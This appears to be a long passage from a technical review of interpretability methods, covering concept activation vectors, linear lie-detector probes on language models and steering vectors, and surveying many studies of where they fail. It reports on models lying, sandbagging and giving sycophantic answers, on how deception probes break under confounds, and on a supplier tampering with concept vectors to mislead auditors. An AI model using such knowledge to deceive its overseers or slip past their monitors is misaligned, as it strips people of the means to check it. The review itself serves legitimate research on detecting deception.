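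Inspecting the examples can reveal a crude bias, such as striped pictures that all show shirts, but a person is unlikely to notice the small changes that Brown and Kvinge made. They also tried DeepDream, which generates a picture from a CAV and which Kim and colleagues had suggested for checking what a CAV represents. Apart from odd colours, the pictures from tampered CAVs still looked like the original concepts. This was a small test, and it visualised two layers other than the one the attack targeted, so inspecting the targeted layer might work better. Adding noise to suspicious examples and watching for a change in the score is not a reliable check either, since noise can also change the score of untampered examples.

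*Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (Sinha, Huai and colleagues, 2022) proposes training on manipulated inputs to defend concept bottleneck models, which predict the class from concept scores. This may suit a developer building a new model, but it can't help an auditor explain an existing one, because retraining would change the model under examination.

An auditor can edit the concept in pictures of the class and measure how the model's output changes. This test uses neither concept examples nor gradients, either of which the model's supplier might have manipulated. The auditor should choose the pictures and make the edits, because a supplier who did so could select cases that give the desired answer.

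## Whether the same failures affect language-model probes

Researchers fit the same kind of vector to language models, often to detect when a model is lying, and call the classifier a linear probe. A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes activations for every token at every layer. To build a probe, a researcher collects labelled texts, such as statements marked "true" or "false", and records the activations at one layer and one token position, or averages them over several tokens. The researcher then fits a linear classifier to predict the labels from these activations. With true/false labels, the classifier's weights are a filter-CAV for truth.

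Unlike TCAV, a probe needs no class and no gradient, so it can show what a model encodes but not what it uses. The two can come apart, as Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026), in *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, found in two systems that grade spoken English. One reads transcripts and the other also receives the audio. In one layer of the audio system, a classifier identified the speaker's gender with 85% accuracy, yet the gender CAV was almost perpendicular to the gradient of the grade. In the last hidden layer of the transcript system, a classifier identified Dutch speakers with only 66% accuracy, but their CAV had a cosine similarity of 0.48 with the gradient. (Dutch candidates also scored 0.82 points higher than the others on a six-point scale, so this CAV probably represents proficiency too.)

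The layers' different sizes may explain some of this contrast. Labroo and colleagues measured accuracy on the same 1,657 speakers they used to fit the classifiers. The audio layer has 2,048 activations, enough for an unrestricted linear classifier to fit almost any labelling of 1,657 points, while the transcript layer has only 20. Refitting the classifiers to random labels would show how much of the 85% accuracy has nothing to do with gender.

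### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, turned this idea into a standard check. They fitted probes to ELMo, a language model, to identify each word's part of speech from 45 tags. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random tag and used the same tag wherever that word appeared. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorise them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

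A linear probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network did about as well on the real task (97.3%) but scored 92.8% on the control, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe was slightly less accurate (96.6%) but more selective (31.4 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to recognise individual words.

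*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises this check because a control task treats "love" as always a noun or always a verb, which makes the task unlike real language and rewards memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task and looked like the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The model's activations can still help a probe predict random tags, because they also encode which word is present.

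Newer controls test a specific alternative explanation for a probe's accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC in one model and 0.263 in another.

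*Understanding AI from the Inside* goes too far in treating high selectivity as evidence that the activations encode the target property, because a probe that detects a correlated property can also be highly selective. For example, a probe meant to detect truth might instead respond to how probable a statement is. It would do well on ordinary true and false statements and badly on random labels, so its selectivity would be high. Control tasks can expose memorisation, but they expose reliance on a correlated property only if the researcher designs them to test for it.

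### Transfer to new texts

The performance of language-model probes depends heavily on their training texts. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B. Each training example contained an instruction to play an honest or a deceptive person, followed by a factual statement. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the choice of facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. In Llama 3.3 70B, the wording explained 71.0%.

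On one dataset, where the model is pressured to lie about facts it otherwise gets right, the standard instructions gave the probe an AUC of 0.374, which is worse than guessing. Instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised it to 0.697. But Natarajan and colleagues chose the best instructions for each dataset using that dataset's own results, which overstates the improvement. When they chose one probe in advance for all ten datasets, the average AUC rose only from 0.689 to 0.721.

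When a probe generalises poorly, the activations usually contain enough information for a better one. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B. Its AUC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two tests about insider trading, and 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Probes trained on the test settings themselves reached 0.87 to 0.95, even though they used only the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most. The role-play probe had relied on directions that worked for role-play but not elsewhere. When a language model read descriptions of the 100 directions and chose 19 that seemed likely to generalise, the AUC rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on the harder insider-trading test, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging.

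Researchers still disagree about whether a general truth direction exists. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct on seven sets of questions, including trivia, biology and arithmetic. Probes transferred between similar sets but mostly failed on others, and training on six sets together didn't solve the problem for the seventh. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found better transfer between statements that were true by definition, fact, logic, fiction or ethics. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of these five types worked well on the others. But it performed close to chance, with an AUC of about 0.55, on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on every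 type, including the sycophantic lies, worked on all of them.

These findings are less contradictory than they look. Azizian and colleagues also found that a probe trained on all seven sets was only slightly worse than seven separate ones. In both studies, then, a single direction works if the training texts include the kind of case on which the researcher will test it. This doesn't require the model to have a general representation of truth. If truth shifts the activations along $u_1$ in one domain and along a perpendicular $u_2$ in another, the combined direction $u_1+u_2$ detects both shifts, because

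$$(u_1+u_2)\cdot u_1=\lVert u_1\rVert^2>0,$$

and likewise for $u_2$. In fact, simply adding up the seven separate probes of Azizian and colleagues worked about as well as training one on everything. For someone trying to catch an unfamiliar kind of lie, success on familiar kinds is weak reassurance.

### Correlated properties

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, noted that earlier truth probes failed on statements containing "not". Their data suggest that these probes may have learned how probable a text is instead of whether it is true. For statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text. For the negated versions, the correlation was −0.63, because the model still gives "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that had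 learned probability would therefore do well on the plain statements and badly on the negated ones. Training on both kinds of statement weakens the correlation between truth and probability.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough test of current lie detectors. They had language models answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and as one of 15 characters who reject the facts, such as a flat-earther. A probe could succeed on this dataset by recognising the character's prompt, so they also placed both answers after the same character prompt.

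Three further tests reverse a link that usually holds in training data:

- In the likelihood test, earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes the false answer more probable.
- In the belief test, the model plays someone who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.
- In the compliance test, the prompt asks for square brackets, but the correct answer comes in round ones.

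The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B. A value below 0.5 means that the probe usually ranks the false answer higher.

| Training texts | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Statements after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
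| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On the compliance test, every older probe in the table usually scored the false answer that followed the instruction higher than the true one. A CAV that responds to a correlated concept fails in the same way, and the remedy in both cases is to break the correlation in the training data. For the new probe, von Klinski and colleagues added questions where the prompt orders the model to answer wrongly, so that truth no longer correlated with obedience or probability. Because they designed the training data to pass the three reversal tests, the results with character prompts are better evidence that the probe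 improved. Some confounders probably remain, since in Gemma 4 the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three reversal tests almost perfectly but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes an extreme case in which truth and the instructed answer coincide in every training text. The truth probes fail even though truth remains linearly recoverable from the activations.

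Good transfer can also be an artefact. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But each subject had only 12 facts, and the lies shared a template, so the probe may have learned the template. *Rift* acknowledges this.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count a false statement as a lie even when the model is playing a character who believes it. Ying and colleagues have a dataset in which they ask the model to play a dishonest person and count its true statements as lies, because the user expects false ones. A probe that detected literal truth perfectly would get every case in that dataset wrong, so low scores there are partly due to how the dataset defines a lie.

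### Different vectors, same decisions

Ying and colleagues found that most of their probes had cosine similarities near zero, even when one worked almost perfectly on another's data. A different measure predicted transfer far better, explaining 98% of the variation in AUC compared with 56% for cosine similarity:

$$\frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\,w_B}},$$

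where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the two probes' weights and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations. This is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts, which is why it works so well. It can't forecast performance on an unknown kind of lie, because computing it requires a probe already trained on that kind.

Suppose one activation has a variance of 100 and another has a variance of 0.01. The probes (1, 5) and (1, −5) have a cosine similarity of −0.92, but their scores have a correlation of 0.995 because the second activation hardly varies. The probes are interchangeable as detectors but not as CAVs, because their sensitivities for a class with gradient (1, 1) are 6 and −4.

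### Classifier weights or difference of means

The same distinction helps explain why researchers disagree about how to compute a probe. Marks and Tegmark proposed using the difference of means, which they called a mass-mean probe, because logistic regression can tilt away from the truth direction. They found that the mass-mean probe was about as accurate as other probes, and that intervening on the activations along its direction had more effect on the model's output. For new texts from the same source as the training texts, they recommended correcting for the covariance, which gives the linear discriminant.

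*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) still includes the mass-mean probe as a baseline for detecting deception. Ying and colleagues compared that probe with logistic regression and the linear discriminant, and chose logistic regression because it transferred best across the types of truth they studied. The theory of filters and patterns would predict this result for detection.

Regularisation can also change the conclusions drawn from language-model probes. Ying and colleagues report that training a model to be a chat assistant moves its representation of sycophantic lies away from that of other falsehoods. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on other types of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUC of 0.62, compared with 0.74 in the model before chat training. In two Qwen models, Ying and colleagues found the shift only when they raised the penalty on large probe weights from 0.0001 to 1.

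### Layers and tokens

Layer and token choice had little effect in the study of 2,000 probes, but this may not hold elsewhere, because the study covered only three layers and averaged over tokens that all followed the same instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues normally picked the earliest layer with the best accuracy on held-out training data. For two probes this would have meant layers 4 and 5, so they instead used a separate deception dataset, which led them to layers 22 and 36.

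The choice of tokens matters a lot when only part of a text expresses the concept. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied concepts such as joy, with labels showing which tokens express them. Most of these tokens scored no higher than some tokens without the concept, and only a few, with extremely high scores, gave reliable evidence of it. The table compares ways of deciding whether a text contains a concept, using Llama 3.2 11B Vision. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is lower when a method misses concepts or raises false alarms.

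| Text dataset | Random token | Last token | Average of tokens | Highest-scoring token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

The last token, a common choice for probes, did no better than a random one. Detection was usually best when only the top 5–10% of the tokens labelled with the concept passed the threshold.

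Goldberg and colleagues trace the pattern to attention, the step in which each token takes in information from other tokens. In their model, some attention heads both look for a concept and write it back along the same direction. One such step multiplies the difference between two tokens' concept scores by

$$1+\lambda\gamma V,$$

where $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are the strengths of the writing and the looking, and $V$ is the variance of the scores, weighted by attention. Differences therefore grow from layer to layer. If a few scores are already much higher than the rest, the differences among high scores grow fastest. The theory doesn't explain where that initial imbalance comes from.

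Using the highest token score makes false alarms more likely in long texts. If each irrelevant token had an independent 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, the chance of a false alarm would be about 10% in a text of 100 tokens and 63% in one of 1,000. The method may also work less well for truth than for joy, because a statement only becomes true or false once it is complete. Marks and Tegmark therefore read truth from the activations at the punctuation that ends the sentence. Activations at the last word sometimes grouped statements by that word, such as "China", regardless of whether the statements were true.

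### What carries over and what is untested

Like concept activation vectors, language-model probes clearly depend on the examples used to train them and can detect a correlated property instead of the intended concept. Either failure can push a probe's AUC far below 0.5. Probes also vary with the random examples drawn, as Wenkmann and Garreau's tests on BERT and SmolLM2 showed.

Language-model probes don't have the noise that TCAV gets from counting signs, because a probe's score changes smoothly with its weights, though a yes/no decision near the threshold can still flip. Probes also don't use TCAV's significance test. Because they don't use a class gradient, they can't produce contradictory class scores at different layers, but a probe can still work at one layer and fail at another.

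Researchers have done little to measure how far a probe's weights differ from the true concept direction in language models. They could do this by comparing the weights with the change in activations between two sentences that differ in a single fact, as others have done with edited pictures. The persona tests cover only single replies from models of up to 70 billion parameters, so they don't show how a lie detector would behave when a model gradually takes on a character over a long conversation.

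## Whether the same failures affect steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a language model's activations to change what it writes, for example to make it more formal or less willing to flatter. In the most common recipe, contrastive activation addition, they collect questions with two possible answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. They record the activations at one layer for each question $x_i$ with the first answer $y_i^{+}$ and with the second answer $y_i^{-}$, and average the differences:

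$$v=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[a(x_i,y_i^{+})-a(x_i,y_i^{-})\big].$$

The steering vector $v$ is a pattern-CAV fitted to matched pairs. Steering adds $\lambda v$ to the same layer's activations while the model runs, where $\lambda$ is the strength.

Steering is a harder test of a direction than a TCAV score, because a steering vector must change the output visibly without ruining the rest of the text. TCAV uses only the sign of a tiny step's effect on one logit. In the toy network, picture 2's zebra logit had positive sensitivity to "striped", and any step shorter than about 1.4 in that direction would have raised it, but a step of length 2 lowered it.

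### Inputs that respond in the opposite direction

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) ran the first large reliability test in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They steered two chat models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about traits and attitudes. For each question, they subtracted the logit of the unwanted answer from that of the wanted one and measured how this difference changed across seven steering strengths. On several datasets, steering shifted the difference toward the unwanted answer for almost half the questions.

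The answer's label was part of the cause. The researchers had randomised whether the wanted answer was "A" or "B", so the labels should have cancelled out of the average difference. But some datasets were easier to steer when the wanted answer was "A" and others when it was "B". Balancing the examples removes a correlated concept from a vector, but the model can still respond differently to the same vector in different prompts.

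Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used the same Llama model and 36 datasets. Steering shifted the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of all test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% by dataset. It worked best where the individual differences $a(x_i,y_i^{+})-a(x_i,y_i^{-})$ pointed in similar directions and where the positive and negative activations were well separated along the steering vector.

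Random draws mattered much less once there were enough examples. Vectors built from 5 to 30 examples varied widely, but those built from 200 to 500 had cosine similarities above 0.99 with one another. Such stability is compatible with poor agreement between examples. If all the differences have the same length and an average cosine similarity $c$ with one another, two vectors from separate sets of $n$ examples have an expected similarity of about

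$$\frac{c}{c+(1-c)/n}.$$

With $c=0.36$ and $n=250$ this is 0.99, yet a typical single difference lies 53 degrees from the vector. More examples would make the average more stable but would not make it fit any one question better. Braun (2026) concludes in the longer thesis version, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, that one straight direction is often too simple for the behaviour, much as no single CAV fits a concept that forms several clusters.

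Both studies used older models and one-word answers, so the figure of one third may not hold for current models writing free text. But steering still fails for some behaviours. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, built vectors for 67 behaviours in three newer models. Depending on the model, only 47 to 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were built for.

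### How the prompts shape the vector

Steering vectors depend on the wording of the prompts, much as CAVs depend on the choice of photo collection. Braun and colleagues built vectors from the same questions using seven kinds of prompt, which differed, for instance, in whether they included an instruction or worked examples. The resulting vectors had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, although they steered about equally well on average. *VERS* (2026) builds a direction that shortens a model's written reasoning. Changing the reasoning texts used to build it barely changed the direction, but five paraphrases of one template gave vectors with an average cosine similarity of only 0.754, which corresponds to an angle of about 41 degrees.

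Tighter control of the contrast has a drawback for steering vectors too. *AmbiSteer* (2026) points out that multiple-choice prompts differing only in the final answer letter keep everything else constant, but that the researcher then applies a vector from multiple-choice answers to ordinary prose. CAVs fitted to matched pairs from a single setting have the same weakness.

### Detecting a concept and producing it

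*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) tested detection and steering separately for 500 concepts, at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For detection, each method had to distinguish texts that contained the concept from those that didn't. For steering, another language model gave each reply three scores from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

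The comparison includes sparse autoencoders, networks that learn, without labels, to split activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It also includes ReFT-r1, a vector that Wu and colleagues trained for both tasks together.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
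| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe and the difference of means detected concepts equally well, but the probe was less than half as effective at steering. Choosing an autoencoder feature that was better at detection did not improve steering.

The detection scores are less impressive given that a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914. The choice of negative texts may also have made the difference of means perform worse. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive texts, while the negative ones came from the Gemma model and were the same for every concept. Like CAVs that share a negative set, all 500 vectors may therefore have a common component, in this case the difference between GPT-4o-mini's writing and Gemma's. Nobody has measured how much this affected the method's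 performance.

Sparse autoencoders' low ranking on the benchmark also depends on how researchers choose the features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labelled features with a supervised procedure and came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses little compute.

The theory of filters and patterns predicts the gap between the probe and the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested this prediction more directly in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* by varying the ridge penalty, which turns the weights from the linear discriminant towards the difference of means as it grows. They set the steering strength for each direction so that the model's predictions on unrelated sentences changed by the same amount, which prevents a direction from appearing to steer better just because it disturbs the model more.

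In three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, vectors fitted with a penalty near the average variance of an activation detected truthfulness and sentiment best, with AUCs of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the difference of means. Vectors fitted with a penalty of 10 to 316 times the average variance steered best. For truthfulness, the best detector had 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference of means.

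For sentiment, the best detector already steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between the two did 27–56% better. But when the researchers used the same texts for detection and steering, this gain disappeared in two of the models and shrank in the third. The order of the two optima was more robust, and held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. (The criterion also counts cases where detection and steering favour the same directions.)

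A difference of means can fail as well. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B about real places and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the two perfectly. Adding the difference of means in the "invented" direction should have made the model decline to answer more often, but the model made up more answers instead. This shows that the model can encode unfamiliarity without using it to decline. The vector may still represent unfamiliar names correctly, because it was computed from a contrast between questions, not between answering and declining.

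*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports small tests, on a different kind of model, of seven ways to turn a readable signal of correctness into a steering direction. None consistently raised the share of correct answers.

### When a readable direction has an effect

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain why one vector can work in some contexts and fail in others. Let $p$ be the model's probabilities for the next token, and let $r$ be 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for all others. Let $J$ hold the rates at which the output logits change with the activations, so that $Jv$ gives the change in every token's logit. For a small step along $v$, the probability of the concept's tokens changes at the rate

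$$\underbrace{\sigma_p(Jv)}_{\text{capacity}}\times\underbrace{\sigma_p(r)}_{\text{responsiveness}}\times\underbrace{\operatorname{corr}_p(r,Jv)}_{\text{alignment}},$$

where $\sigma_p$ and $\operatorname{corr}_p$ are the standard deviation and correlation over the vocabulary, weighted by $p$.

Capacity is how strongly the step affects the output. Responsiveness is $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$, where $P$ is the total probability of the concept's tokens. It is 0.5 when $P$ is one half but only 0.03 when $P$ is 0.001, so even a perfect direction can hardly promote a concept that doesn't fit the sentence. Alignment is whether the step favours the right tokens. Only alignment can be negative, so a count of signs like TCAV's would reflect only alignment.

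The researchers measured the three factors for 50 concepts in four models, then steered with the difference of means. Compared with cases where all three factors were in their top quarter, low capacity cut the steering effect by 84% and low responsiveness cut it by 95%, while low alignment could reverse it. These results partly follow from the maths, since the effect of a small step is the product of the three factors, but the experiment also shows that the unfavourable cases often occur in ordinary text.

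Alignment also varied widely between contexts. In most of the models, the best directions for promoting the same concept in two different contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. A fixed vector will therefore be badly aligned with some inputs, which could explain many of the questions in the earlier studies on which steering had the opposite of its intended effect.

Shafran and Geva repaired linear probes by restricting their weights to the 128 directions to which the output was most sensitive. This improved steering by 17–118%, depending on the model, but lowered detection accuracy from 93.8% to 90.4%. The repaired probes often steered only as well as the difference of means, so someone who wants only to steer has little reason to prefer them.

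### Choosing a layer

Tan and colleagues found that one layer worked best for most of their datasets. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, shows that this doesn't hold for every kind of concept. In Gemma-2-2B, a small neural network could recover the answers to prompts like "Paris is the capital of" from the middle layer, but adding a difference-of-means vector there had no effect. Steering worked only in late layers, where the model's output step could already decode the answer, but a refusal vector worked at the middle layer of another model.

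In AxBench, the difference of means worked better at the earlier of the two layers in both models. In the smaller model, it scored 0.297 at the earlier layer and 0.178 at the later one. This may disagree with Billa's result because the tasks differed. Billa measured the probability of a single next word, and a vector added near the output can raise that word's logit almost directly. Wu and colleagues tested whether the model worked a concept into a whole reply, which probably requires more processing in later layers. A researcher who tries only one layer and sees no effect has therefore learned little about the concept.

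### Traits that move together

Correlated traits are a problem for steering vectors, as they are for CAVs. Ong and colleagues steered each behaviour that responded to its own vector and had a language model score the replies on all 67 behaviours. In 33–50% of pairs, steering one behaviour significantly changed the other. The typical change was 0.20–0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. A single dimension, from terse to elaborate replies, explained about 64% of the variation.

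Cosine similarity, the usual check for entangled CAVs, explained at most 19% of the variation in these side effects. One reason is that two vectors have a single cosine similarity, while the side effects can depend on which vector is used to steer. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough.

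Two steering vectors can have a cosine similarity of zero and still affect each other's behaviours, and these effects can have opposite signs. In an invented example, behaviours $A$ and $B$ have steering vectors $v_A=(1,0)$ and $v_B=(0,1)$, and their scores have gradients $g_A=(1,-1)$ and $g_B=(1,1)$. Each vector raises the score for its own behaviour, since $g_A\cdot v_A=g_B\cdot v_B=1$. Adding $v_A$ also raises the score for $B$, because $g_B\cdot v_A=1$, but adding $v_B$ lowers the score for $A$, because $g_A\cdot v_B=-1$.

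Such links are not always a fault in the vector. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) steered three models along two scales from an international survey of values, and moving a model along one scale also moved it along the other. People's answers to the survey are correlated in a similar way. Steering with prompts instead of vectors did not remove the link, so balancing the examples might not remove it either.

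### Strength and fluency

Steering can make a model's writing less fluent, a failure that TCAV can't share because it doesn't generate text. In AxBench, stronger steering made replies follow their instructions less well with every method. At the earlier layers, even the concept became less prominent once the strength passed a certain point. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports a coherence score of 49.3 for steered text and about 88 for prompted text.

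Shafran and Geva's results may explain why the trade-off is hard to avoid. While the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely. Other tokens gained substantially only at steering strengths that damaged the text. If a concept doesn't suit the prompt, there may therefore be no strength at which its vector adds the concept and keeps the text fluent.

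Some models can also detect steering. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Gemma3-27B was asked about injected concepts and reported one in 10.8% of trials steered at one strength and in none of the unsteered trials. It is unknown whether this affects ordinary steering experiments, but researchers could mistake a model's response to the disturbance for the effect of the concept.

### Does successful steering validate a direction?

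Steering is better evidence than detection accuracy that a vector represents its concept, because it shows that the vector affects the model's output, while a probe shows only a correlation. It isn't proof, though researchers sometimes treat it that way. If honest answers in the examples are also more hedged than dishonest ones, an "honesty" vector partly represents hedging. A judge who mistakes hedged answers for honest ones would then report success even if the model had only become vaguer.

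Very different vectors might also have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, note that if $Jv_0=0$, then $v$ and $v+v_0$ change the output equally for small steps. In tests on two models, adding random perpendicular vectors made little difference to five traits. For sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, two vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.54 gave similar results.

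The mathematical point is sound, at least within one context. The experiments are weaker support because they compare steered texts with other steered texts, so two vectors that both did almost nothing would also look equivalent. This is a real possibility for the sentiment pair, because one of its vectors was a principal component. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so there was no reason to expect the vector to raise sentiment rather than lower it.

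Some apparent steering successes also occur with random directions. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "unknown" on factual questions. Where the model had been wrong and unsure, "I don't know" answers rose by 18 to 44 percentage points, but random directions with the same side effect also added 1 to 9 points. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) uses a stricter control for a related test, which removes a direction from the activations. The paper repeats the removal with a direction that failed an earlier check, to see whether that also changes behaviour.

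A failed steering test is also inconclusive, because the strength may have been too low. Galeone and colleagues found a direction that controls whether Gemma 2-2B wraps JSON data in formatting marks. The model always added the marks at strengths below 2.5 and never did above 3.5, so a test that went no higher than 2 would have missed the effect.

To validate a vector, researchers therefore need to test it at several strengths and in more than one layer, using prompts in which the concept could plausibly appear. They should also score the traits most likely to be confused with the concept, and include cases that separate those traits from it. For the honesty vector, these could be questions where the honest answer is blunt and the dishonest one is hedged. If steering still makes the model choose the blunt answer, hedging can't explain the result.
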